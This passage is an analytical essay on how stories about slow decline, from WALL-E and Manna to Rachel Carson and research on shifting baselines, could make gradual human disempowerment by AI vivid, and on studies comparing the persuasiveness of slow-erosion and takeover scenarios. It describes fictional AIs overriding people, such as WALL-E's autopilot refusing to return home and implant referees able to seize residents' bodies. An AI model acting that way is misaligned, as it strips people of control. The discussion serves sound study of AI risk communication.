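As an example of human control, however, Australia is at least as worrying as America. Surgeons replace three bones in each resident's neck with a computer that carries all signals between brain and body. Robot referees watch what everyone sees and feels. If someone seems about to hit another person, a referee can disconnect the attacker's brain from their muscles and take over the body. The residents make the rules, and Jacob's guide insists that the implant, unlike Manna, only does what its owner asks. But the residents couldn't rebel if the referees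 went wrong, because the referees can disconnect their muscles. When Jacob asks what would stop somebody from turning everyone into zombies, the guide replies that the system thinks for itself and has stricter morals than most people, so the residents' safety depends on that being true.

About half the residents spend nearly all their time in virtual worlds while the implant feeds and exercises their bodies. Jacob settles in an old-fashioned village, makes clay pots and says his life is perfect. The headset chapters are gripping, although no single event decides anything, because each update takes something more away from characters we know. The Australian chapters include an escape but are less gripping, because they consist mostly of questions and answers about the facilities.

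### WALL-E and its critics

HiLoBooks serialised Forster's story in 2015 and credited it with predicting a "WALL-E-type dystopia". Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008), directed by Andrew Stanton, opens about 700 years after people left an Earth buried in rubbish. Buy n Large, a company that ran the shops and eventually the government, sent them on what was supposed to be a five-year cruise. Their descendants lie in floating chairs, drink their meals from cups and talk by video to people right next to them. The company once profited from this, and the ship still advertises to its passengers, though apparently nobody is left to collect the money.

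The film shows the decline in a few seconds, with a row of portraits in which each of the ship's captains is fatter than the last and the autopilot in the background is a little closer. The current captain has almost nothing to do except read the morning announcements. When a robot brings a living plant from Earth, he wants to go home, but the autopilot refuses because the company's chief executive decided centuries earlier that Earth was beyond saving and secretly ordered the autopilots never to return. The captain struggles to his feet, switches the autopilot to manual, and takes everybody home to plant crops.

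In a 2022 paper on AI risk, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika used WALL-E to illustrate "enfeeblement", in which people hand over so much work that they can no longer govern themselves. The concept fits the passengers well but the autopilot less well, since the autopilot is enforcing an outdated human order. The film's portrayal of recovery is also optimistic, because the designers left a manual switch within reach and people seem to learn farming quickly after 700 years without it.

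Some critics dispute what the passengers' bodies mean. In Slate in 2008, Daniel Engber objected that the film equates being fat with wrecking the planet, and that the comparison works only for viewers who already think fat people are lazy and weak-willed. Stanton said he had been thinking of the bone and muscle loss that astronauts suffer, and of giant babies. The film does mention bone loss, but it also makes a joke of passengers who fall out of their chairs and can't get up.

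Disability critics have a related complaint about the hoverchairs in *WALL-E*. For someone who uses a powered wheelchair, the chair is a source of independence, much like the machines that Butler's second scholar describes as extra limbs. The film treats standing up as the moment the captain becomes fully human again, and plays the fanfare from *2001: A Space Odyssey* over it. Whether people have lost control of their lives depends much more on whether they can choose where the chair goes than on whether they can stand.

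Fiction linked dependence on machines to physical decline before *WALL-E*. In "The Machine Stops," Forster introduces Vashti as a "swaddled lump of flesh" with a face as white as a fungus. In *Manna*, Jacob's guide boasts that there are no fat people in Australia, thanks to the implant. People in Jacob's new society stay fit, unlike the passengers in *WALL-E*, but they do so by letting a computer run their bodies.

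### Ways of showing a slow loss

Forster and Pixar both start their stories late in the decline, which lets the audience compare the characters' lives with their own and work out what has been lost. But starting late skips most of the small steps, which someone arguing for slow erosion needs to make believable. We learn that the passengers in *WALL-E* stopped walking, but not why any generation considered this reasonable.

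Brain instead shows forty years of change through one man's jobs. Jacob is 15 when he first wears a headset and about 55 when he is living in terrafoam. Williamson shows change over a much shorter time through Underhill's hands. Early in the story Underhill whistles as he mends a sagging screen door, because he likes working with tools, so the final image of his folded hands is much sadder than a general remark about automation would be.

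Most of these stories also include someone who objects. Kuno has seen the hills, Sledge remembers a time before the humanoids, and Jacob's father can imagine what comes next. In *WALL-E* the role goes partly to a robot that has spent centuries collecting things people left behind, including a tape of the musical *Hello, Dolly!*. An objector gives readers someone to side with, but is usually right from the start, which makes everyone else look foolish. The councillors in the invented city are not foolish, and a story about them would need readers to agree with each decision and still dread where they lead.

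All five works treat comfort as a possible sign of loss, but it can also be read as a benefit. The humanoids promise a life of leisure in their booklet, and Williamson's readers see a trap. The women who visit Jacob promise much the same thing in a catalogue of more than 3,000 pages. He signs up within the hour, and Brain evidently expects his readers to be pleased for him. The two offers differ mainly in whether the people being served can still say no, and no one could tell that from the booklet or the catalogue.

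### Do these stories need a decisive event?

Four of the five works borrow a breakdown, a revolt or an escape from stories built around a decisive event, but in most of them it has surprisingly little effect on the outcome.

| Work | Event near the end | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" | Breakdown | Kills people who had already lost control |
| "With Folded Hands" | Failed revolt | Ends Underhill's hope, but not the humanoids' rule |
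| "The Evitable Conflict" | None | Nothing |
| *Manna* | Escape | Frees Jacob and Burt, and leaves America as it was |
| *WALL-E* | Successful revolt | Gives people back control of the ship |

Only *WALL-E* has an event that settles whether people will govern themselves. The breakdown in Forster's story and the failed revolt in Williamson's reveal a loss of control that happened earlier, and the escape in Brain's gives one man a happy ending. A writer can evidently describe a slow loss of control and still end the plot with an event. This may be useful to AI researchers who write forecasts as stories.

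It is harder to show that a story can do without the event altogether. Asimov does without it in a short story, where a mystery holds the reader's interest, and Brain does so for a few chapters, but neither proves that it would work for a whole novel or a two-hour film. Five famous works are also a poor sample, because eventless stories that bored their readers tend to be forgotten.

The adaptations may be better evidence, since they show how the same idea changed when someone reworked it for a larger audience. When Williamson expanded his story into the novel *The Humanoids* (1949), his editor, John W. Campbell, asked for an ending in which people defeat the robots with powers of the mind. The 2004 film *I, Robot* borrowed Asimov's premise of a machine that takes control for humanity's own good. Asimov's book of the same name ends with a quiet conversation, but in the film the computer sends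 robots to confine people to their homes by force, until the hero destroys it. Campbell and the film studio both expected audiences to want a fight.

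## What slow environmental harm shows about telling a slow story

People who write about pollution, overfishing or climate change have spent decades looking for ways to make gradual harm hold an audience. They have to keep to what happened, unlike a film studio, which can add a robot uprising to a story about slow loss. Researchers have tested some of these methods in experiments, which give better evidence than five works of fiction can.

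### Slow violence

In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon gives the name "slow violence" to harm that is gradual, dispersed over many places and years, and seldom seen as violence. One of his examples is Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnam. In 2003 a New York Times editorial said that the United States had killed or helped to kill at least 1.5 million people "during our dozen years there". Nixon objects to the phrase because people kept dying after those years. The spray contained dioxins, which build up in ducks and fish and then in the people who eat them, and its victims include children born decades after the war.

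Nixon gives several reasons why it is hard to draw attention to such harm. Poison collecting in body fat makes a less striking picture than a burning tower. A politician who pays to prevent harm thirty years from now gets no credit before the next election, whereas a tax rebate arrives next August. People may fall ill so long after the cause that nobody counts them as casualties, and they find it hard to win compensation. Companies that profit from delay can also prolong it. Nixon quotes a memo in which the political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep stressing scientific uncertainty about global warming, because voters would change their views if they thought the science was settled.

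Most of the victims are poor. They often live closest to the pollution and have the least access to doctors, scientists and journalists. Nixon opens the book with a 1991 World Bank memo that called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". The bank's chief economist, Lawrence Summers, signed the memo and later said the passage was ironic.

Nixon also describes "displacement without moving", in which people stay where they are while the land loses what made it habitable. Similarly, the council in the invented city kept its chamber, votes and procedures but lost the staff who could have carried out a different decision.

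The geographer Thom Davies has questioned whether slow violence is out of sight, as Uneven Earth's *Slow violence* (2021) recounts. People who drink poisoned water usually know that something is wrong, and the people who haven't noticed live elsewhere. This is partly true of AI, since a dismissed analyst knows what happened to her job. But a resident whose potholes get repaired faster may see no sign that anything is wrong.

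### Bhopal after the gas leak

Nixon's first full case is Bhopal in India, where toxic gas leaked from Union Carbide's pesticide factory one night in December 1984. Nixon cites estimates of 4,000 to 15,000 immediate deaths, and by some estimates 100,000 people were still ill when he wrote. Before the leak, the parent company had cut safety procedures and supervisors to save money. Afterwards it withheld details of the chemicals, which made treatment harder. Western media paid more sustained attention to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, partly because the fallout threatened Western Europe and partly because it fitted a familiar story about communism.

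Indra Sinha's novel *Animal's People* (2007) is set in a fictional version of Bhopal twenty years after the gas leak. Its 19-year-old narrator calls himself Animal because the poison twisted his spine when he was six and he walks on all fours. Campaigners have spent two decades trying to bring the American bosses to court. The case has gone through thirteen judges, but the bosses have never appeared.

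Nixon thinks novels about slow violence suffer from a "drama deficit", which tempts writers into sentimentality and moralising. Sinha avoids both with a narrator, Animal, who is rude, funny and, for much of the book, more troubled by his virginity than by the pollution. Animal's body keeps the harm in view, so Sinha doesn't have to keep explaining it. The leak plays a fairly small part, and by the end the long aftermath seems like the main event.

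However, Sinha could rely on a sudden disaster that many readers had heard of. Rachel Carson had no such disaster to write about in *Silent Spring* (1962), another of Nixon's examples, which warned that the insecticide DDT was building up in soil, birds and people. She began with a page or two about an invented American town where a white powder falls on the roofs, the livestock sicken and the birds stop singing. She then said that no single town had suffered all of this, but that each misfortune had happened somewhere. The book caused a public outcry, and the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972.

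Nixon calls Carson and Sinha writer-activists, along with Ken Saro-Wiwa, who campaigned against oil pollution in the Niger Delta, and Wangari Maathai, who founded Kenya's Green Belt Movement. He thinks such writers should help readers imagine threats that nobody can see, and win a hearing for people whose testimony officials ignore. He warns against glamorising the writer's role, which he says requires constant compromise and reinvention. His evidence is close readings and political history, which can't show how much a particular way of telling the story changed readers' minds.

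### Forgetting what used to be normal

Even people who watch a decline closely may underestimate it. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly explained how this happens in a short 1995 essay. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, he says he wrote it quickly, after a journal editor asked him to fill a page that another author had failed to deliver.

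Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal, and measures losses from there. The next generation does the same, starting with fewer fish. Suppose a stock shrinks by 30% during each scientist's career. After four careers, 76% of the fish have gone, but no scientist has seen a loss of more than 30%.

Pauly recommended taking old anecdotes seriously. A colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s, used to complain about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his nets. By the time Pauly wrote, bluefin had largely disappeared from those waters, and a scientist relying on recent surveys might not have known they had ever been a nuisance.

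People adjust to unusual weather much faster than that. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted posts about the weather in each county and week, and compared the week's temperature with the county's 1981–1990 average for that time of year. Because some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others since then, they could compare how people who had experienced different recent temperatures reacted to the same departure from the old average, after allowing for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of users.

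In cold weather, a week 3 °C colder than the old average at first prompted extra posts. After more than five years of such weeks, the extra posts had disappeared. In hot, humid weather people seemed to adjust even faster, though the estimates were less precise. The results suggest that people judge today's weather against what they experienced between two and eight years ago, with the most weight on two to four years ago:

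baseline in year *y* = *w*₂*T*(*y*−2) + *w*₃*T*(*y*−3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y*−8),

where *T* is temperature and the weights *w* add up to 1.

If the temperature rises by the same amount, *r*, every year, it is always *r* × *L* above this baseline, where *L* is the average lag in years. With warming of 0.05 °C a year and an average lag of four years, the weather always seems 0.2 °C warmer than normal, even after 60 years, when it is 3 °C warmer than at the start. Moore and colleagues found much the same when they applied their estimated baseline to climate projections with very high emissions. Temperatures stayed only slightly above what people would expect, and in about a quarter of years they were below it.

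People apparently stopped mentioning extreme temperatures that still bothered them. Moore and colleagues tested whether people had learned to cope by measuring the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather, and extreme temperatures still made these posts gloomier after five to ten years. The study covers only average temperatures, and people may remember a flood or wildfire for longer. Twitter users are also not a random sample of Americans, and someone who stops posting about the heat may still believe in climate change.

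If people judged AI in the same way, the speed of change would matter a lot. Suppose AI comes to make 60% of a government's decisions at a steady pace, and the average lag is again four years. The change people notice at any time would be 8 percentage points if the process took 30 years, and 24 points if it took ten. The real lag for AI could be quite different, because nobody experiences the state of a government as directly as the weather. It is also doubtful that people would keep feeling worse, because in relative disempowerment they stay well off. Even a perfect measure of public mood might therefore show nothing wrong.

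### The lake that stopped freezing

Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton, looked for signs of climate change in a town that had no dramatic floods or wildfires. She talked to residents and read old newspapers, and found that skating on the local lake had become much rarer over the past century and that people missed it. She also compared the lake with 19 others around the world that freeze in some winters, and these were freezing less often overall too (Princeton University, 2021).

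Liu, Jake Snell, Thomas Griffiths and Rachit Dubey then tested whether a yes-or-no record makes a slow trend more noticeable, and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. One group saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019. The other saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter, with an equally strong trend. A second experiment used real records from five lakes, and a third returned to the fictional town to ask whether people saw a sudden change. SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the main results:

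| Data | Participants | What they reported | Lake graph | Temperature graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional town | 766 | Impact of climate change, out of 10 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Five real lakes | 235 | Impact of climate change, out of 10 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Fictional town | 392 | Share who saw a sudden change | 73% | 56% |

People who saw the lake graph also thought the temperature had risen more, although their graph didn't show temperatures. *Informing the Boiling Frog* suggests that yes-or-no data create an "illusion" of a sudden shift, and reports that people who saw the lake graph agreed more closely on when the biggest change had happened.

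A simple model shows how steady change can look like a turning point. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below zero. That average varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and its expected value rises steadily from −2 °C to +2 °C over 80 years. The lake freezes in about five winters out of six during the first 20 years, but only one in six during the last 20. People looking at the record will be tempted to pick a year when the ice went away, even though the climate warmed at a constant rate.

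This is the closest test so far of whether a slow trend affects people more when it is presented as a series of yes-or-no events. The effect was about one point on a ten-point scale, which is useful but not huge, and it appeared with both invented and real data. But the experiments can't fully separate the effect of the format from that of the subject. Both groups heard about skating in the fictional town, but only one saw how often it had become impossible. The researchers accept that emotional connection may have contributed. They measured what people thought about the town, and leave it to later work to test whether such graphs lead anyone to act.

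In *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, Dubey recommends the same approach for other familiar losses, such as white Christmases. A year-by-year record of them is accurate, even if it gives people the impression of an abrupt change. A writer on slow erosion would have to be more careful about giving that impression, because readers who expect an abrupt change may decide nothing is wrong until they see one.

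### Do tipping points and deadlines help?

Climate scientists also warn about real thresholds, called tipping points. Past a certain level of warming, part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, keeps changing on its own and may be very hard to restore. Some researchers hoped the idea would stop people from thinking of climate change as slow and controllable.

Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Missing the (tipping) point*, tested whether reading about tipping points raises concern more than reading about climate change in general. They measured concern among 851 adults in Norway before and after half read a text about tipping points and half read a general one of similar length. The tipping-point text raised concern somewhat more, but the effects were very small. Unfamiliarity may be part of the reason, since only 13% of participants could correctly give an example or feature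 of a climate tipping point beforehand, and 52% had little or no familiarity with the idea.

Earlier results were mixed. Nadeau and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Lowe and colleagues, who found that people were more concerned and more willing to act after watching *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film about sudden cooling caused by a change in an ocean current. They also discuss an experiment in which a steady trend did as well as an accelerating one. People read a short message and saw a graph of future temperatures rising either steadily or ever faster. The two groups thought climate change equally risky, and both offered more of a possible prize to environmental groups than people who saw no message.

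The lake graph did better possibly because it showed something that had already happened in a particular place, while the tipping-point texts described an abstract threshold in the future. The film was also about the future, but it had characters and two hours to make people care about them.

Warnings about thresholds could also make people give up. In a survey of the British public, Bellamy (2023) found that people doubted humanity would respond effectively to climate change, and doubted it even more for tipping points. But they strongly supported every response they were asked about, which suggests that pessimism had not made them indifferent.

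The climate scientist Bob Kopp, of Rutgers University, worries more about credibility. According to Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire*, he and his colleagues found many references to a "1.5-degree C tipping point" in the news and in scientific studies. But 1.5 °C is an international target, and the temperatures at which parts of the climate system would tip are very uncertain. If people believe scientists predicted a catastrophe at 1.5 °C and then see none, they may stop listening while the danger is still growing. The year 2024 was already above that level, although the target refers to a long-term average. Environmental Health News' *Scientists question if ‘tipping points’ help or hinder climate action* mentions "potential surprises" as an alternative phrase, which conveys the uncertainty better but is unlikely to alarm people.

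Kopp's concern is plausible, though it is a prediction about how people will react rather than a measured loss of trust. Forecasts about AI run the same risk. Christiano's warning of a high risk of takeover within three years is a probability, so three years without a takeover would not prove it wrong, but many people will remember it as a deadline. Inventing a date for the point of no return in slow erosion would be worse, because nobody could tell whether the date had been right, and people who believed it would have little reason to act after it passed.

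### What carries over to AI

The slow harm of climate change is easier to describe than a slow loss of human influence to AI. Scientists agree on how to measure warming, and attribution studies estimate how much more likely greenhouse gases made a particular heatwave or flood. People who lost their homes can describe the loss on television. There is no agreed way to measure human influence, and no reliable way to estimate how much delegating to AI contributed to a particular bad decision. People who have lost influence may also be comfortable and unaware that they have lost it.

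Fossil fuels, like AI in these stories, began as a benefit. Coal kept families warm for generations before anyone worried about the climate. But a family can switch fuels and stay warm. When a council delegates its budget to an AI, much of the benefit comes from no longer having to make the decisions, so it is harder to keep the benefit and avoid the loss.

Some of AI's disadvantage may be temporary. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide continuously at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, thirty years before climate change became a major political issue in the United States. His record gave later debates a fixed baseline. An institution could start a similar record now by writing down who drafts its budget, how often elected officials change the draft and how long staff take to do the work without AI. It could also interview its analysts before they retire, since their memories may be as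 useful to later researchers as the complaint about tuna was to Pauly. People might still get used to AI, but they could use the record to see how much had changed.

Yes-or-no records should also work in AI stories if the question is well chosen. The invented city could report each year whether a person had written the budget, and the answers might go from yes to no over a decade, much like the lake's record. But hardly anyone misses compiling a budget the way residents missed the skating, and the council might even advertise its tenth year without manual budgeting as an achievement. A better question would be whether a resident who objected to a decision could reach a person with the power to change it, because people are more likely to care about the answer.

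Carson's invented town is harder to copy. Its force came from her assurance that each misfortune had already happened somewhere. A writer could invent a similar town whose councils, hospitals and firms had handed work to AI and could not take it back, but in 2026 there are few well-documented cases to draw on. Many companies still let AI agents look things up but not act. For now, the writer would have to forecast most of what happens in the town, and say so.

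Finding witnesses is difficult for a different reason. The people best able to describe harm from AI today have lost work or received an unfair automated decision. They deserve to be heard, and a story about one of them could hold readers' attention as Animal's does. But readers may conclude that the problem is unemployment or a lack of appeals, and a government could respond with a basic income and a complaints office while continuing to delegate everything else to AI.

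## Whether gradual AI stories persuade as well as takeover stories

A story about AI can convince readers that it might come true, make them feel that somebody should act soon, or show them what to do. One effect doesn't guarantee another. Most people expect to grow old and need a pension, for example, yet many put off saving for one, and some who worry about it don't know where to start.

No published experiment appears to have directly compared slow-erosion stories with takeover stories. The natural guess is that slow-erosion stories are more plausible but less urgent and less useful as a guide to action, and the indirect evidence supports some of this and counts against the rest. Readers have watched offices buy software but have never watched a machine seize a data centre, so slow erosion should be easier to believe. But buying software doesn't alarm people, and even an alarmed reader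 of the invented city's story would find no villain or machine to stop.

### Why detail makes a story seem likely

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one test they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. The rest estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension.

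The invasion of Poland gave people a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine and more believable. Forecasters who weren't told about an invasion may not have considered one, so perhaps their estimates were too low. In that case, the error was more a failure of imagination than of logic. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on these experiments, applies the lesson to futurists, who can make a prediction seem more plausible by adding details that make it less probable.

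Tversky and Kahneman also warned that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome reached by a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose a takeover plot has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole plot has a probability of 0.8^5, or 33%. Now suppose there are five independent routes by which people might lose control of an important institution, each with a probability of 20%. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The single plot may still feel more likely, because each of its steps is likely and none of the five routes is.

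| What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| All five steps of the plot | 33% |
| At least one of five independent routes | 67% |
| At least one of five routes, if a common cause makes all of them happen or none | 20% |
| At least three of five independent routes | 6% |

However, the 67% overstates the probability of catastrophe through slow erosion. Losing control of one institution isn't a catastrophe while others can still help, and if a catastrophe requires losing three, the probability falls to 6%. The routes are also unlikely to be independent, since cheaper AI would make all of them more likely. A takeover could happen in several ways too. The arithmetic therefore can't show which danger is greater, but it suggests that readers will underestimate whichever one a writer presents as a list of possibilities.

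The conjunction fallacy is the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than a general claim that includes it. It does little to make "Gradual Disempowerment" more persuasive, because the paper is mostly a general argument that describes many routes to the same outcome. A story about gradual disempowerment in one city would benefit from the fallacy as much as a takeover plot does.

Writers who don't want the conjunction fallacy to make their scenarios more persuasive can ask readers to count. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When the questions asked how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% made this mistake. Writers could similarly ask readers to imagine 100 possible futures and say in how many of them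 each step happens.

### Getting lost in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied how absorption in a story, which they called transportation, affects readers. They measured it with 15 statements, such as "I could picture myself in the scene of the events described in the narrative". In three of their four experiments, people read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall.

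Green and Brock ran four experiments, with 97, 69, 274 and 258 participants. Readers who were more absorbed in a story held beliefs that agreed more with it, thought better of its main characters and found fewer false notes in it. To test whether absorption caused these effects, the fourth experiment used reading instructions to change how absorbed people were. Those who were less absorbed were also less persuaded. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference, so a note saying that an AI scenario is not a forecast may do little to weaken its effect.

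According to *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of later research, a story needs characters, events that unfold over time, and causes that connect them. It also describes an experiment in which people watching film excerpts paid closest attention at the most suspenseful points. Slow erosion unfolds over time through connected causes, but the 2025 paper has no characters and hardly any suspense. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid thought experiments in books on superintelligence make it very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

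Green and Brock suggest that absorbed readers are less inclined to argue with what they read. A good thriller about an escaped AI could therefore seem more believable than a dull account of government purchasing, even to someone who works in that field. This is a problem for the guess that readers find slow-erosion stories more plausible than takeover stories.

Familiar settings may help slow-erosion stories become as persuasive as takeover stories. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man attending his college fraternity reunion, and those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. The study doesn't establish which caused the other. But the headset chapters of *Manna* are gripping partly because a burger restaurant is easy to picture.

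### Short arguments and headlines

The research group AI Impacts tested arguments about AI risk on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

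AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes one argument close to slow erosion, "loss of control via inferiority", in which AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, people hand it most of them, and humanity loses control of a future that then probably goes badly. The argument nearest to a takeover story is "competent non-aligned agents", in which AI systems with incompatible goals gain the power to achieve them.

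Neither the gradual argument nor the takeover argument had a clear advantage. Both fell in a middle group for raising people's estimates, with the takeover argument listed just ahead. Arguments about human misuse of power, dangerous technologies and the speed of change did better. An argument that competition produces results nobody wants, which resembles Critch's production web, was among the worst.

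The ranking is not very reliable. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. If the 500 people were divided evenly among the eleven arguments, each argument had about 45 readers. With so few readers, even if every argument really moved 20% of them upwards, chance could easily produce anything from 8% to 32% for a particular one. People also rated the control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, the third most compelling.

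An hour-long talk can change people's views more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

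These people had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and some may have felt pressure to agree. The result is still evidence against the idea that newcomers find takeover arguments too far-fetched to consider. Nobody seems to have run the same survey at a talk on gradual disempowerment.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides better evidence on what the public finds believable. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. But people in every group thought harms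 such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than a catastrophe.

Several of those harms appear early in slow-erosion stories, so readers may well accept the beginning, but they may not accept the ending. Someone can be sure that AI will replace many office workers and still think it absurd that governments would stop listening to people as a result.

### The tax office that can't do without its AI

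The closest thing to an experiment with slow-erosion stories is a study of AI in government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked about 1,200 people in Britain to imagine how their country handled taxes, welfare claims and bail. In one version, people did the work slowly and made occasional mistakes. In another, AI did it quickly and cheaply. A third version described the same benefits of AI, followed by dependency on it.

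The two-paragraph dependency version for taxes has the same plot as the invented city's story. The tax office lays off many of its human auditors, and at first people welcome the savings. Then the AI makes systematic errors in the returns of self-employed people, and nobody left on the staff knows enough to find the cause. Experts warn that the office could hardly go back to human auditing, because the specialists and their experience are gone.

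Reading about dependency had a strong effect. Participants rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" on a seven-point scale. Ratings averaged 4.14 among people who had read about human officials and 5.43 among those who had read about dependency. The share who felt a lack of control rose from 45% to 82%. Around two-thirds of those who read about dependency, or about AI decisions that were hard to understand or challenge, wanted the state to use less AI.

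So a slow-erosion story can worry people and give them a political preference, even if it has no coup or AI escape. But Wuttke and colleagues told people to imagine the story was true, so they didn't measure whether anyone thought it would happen. They compared it with an office run by people, not with a takeover story, which might have had an even larger effect. The story also includes experts who explain what has gone wrong, and residents of a real city might not have that help.

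Those residents would mostly see the same things as readers of the benefits-only version. That version raised readers' trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on the same kind of scale, though it also made them feel slightly less in control. A story can therefore alarm people about a process that many of them would like if they lived through its early years.

### From worry to action

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would get Americans to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person saw 15 different sets of four messages and chose the most and least persuasive in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and came last or second to last in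 most demographic groups.

This may offer some support for slow-erosion stories, since many of them begin with jobs, but a message about losing your job is not a story about humanity losing control. The existential risk category could also cover both slow and sudden endings. The survey measured which messages people preferred, not whether anyone signed anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

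Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over familiar harms will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that this pressure might instead produce shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. Audits of AI products would also do little to preserve a council's ability to write its own budget.

Another experiment comes closer to comparing slow and sudden harm, though this was not its purpose. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policies. In one study, with 1,007 people, some wrote about a harm that builds up over years, waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the other, with 894 people, they wrote about a harm that arrives in a day,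 a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their everyday life.

Both studies had two control groups. One read a story by an expert on the same topic, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Compared with | Slow harm (training cuts) | Sudden harm (cyberattack) |
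|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for a policy response | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for a policy response | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (may be chance) | 0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but only the cyberattack stories had a large effect on policy views. A possible explanation is that slow harms are as easy to imagine as sudden ones but harder to turn into a demand for action. However, the two studies differed in many other ways. They measured support with different questions, and the researchers had expected smaller effects for science funding because it is a more partisan subject in the United States. Among people who knew little about science funding, the slow story did increase support, by 0.32 standard deviations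 compared with the expert's story.

A story can also move people without changing what they support. The climate messages in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) increased empathy for people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on policy support or donations.

### What readers of the 2025 paper wanted

Some well-informed readers of the work of Kulveit and colleagues described in online comments what they found missing. These commenters are a handful of people with a strong interest in AI, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the general public would respond, but they explain their reactions in a way that survey participants can't.

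One reader enjoyed the paper, whose examples each illustrated one abstract point, but wanted an ambitious, detailed and "partly arbitrary picture" of how all the points might play out together over time. The reader suggested that the best way to answer the objection that democracy will prevent disempowerment is to work through what cheap machine thinking would do to a democracy over the next five years.

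Another reader liked the argument but thought most people would take "gradual" to mean many decades, a misunderstanding Mowshowitz also tried to correct. The title may therefore make the danger feel less urgent.

A third agreed that concrete stories might help and had written one, but put the probability of anything even roughly like it at 0.1%. They thought each specific version of the future was too unlikely, and that this one seemed closer to science fiction than to reality.

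The first and third readers are both right. More detail makes a scenario easier to examine and believe, but less likely to come true. Takeover scenarios have the same problem and are just as certain to get details wrong. A detailed story can still show that something is possible. The critic who asked how shareholders could lose their purchasing power wanted this kind of proof, and said that a simple caricature would do as long as every step seemed plausible. A probability of 0.1% is not a serious problem for that purpose, provided the writer says which details are arbitrary and which the argument depends on.

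Some readers found the account implausible. One stopped after the executive summary because it seemed unlikely that society would keep roughly its present structure through such a large change, without sudden upheavals. An orderly decline can seem more far-fetched than a sudden takeover to someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years. The guess about plausibility may therefore hold only for people who expect little from AI.

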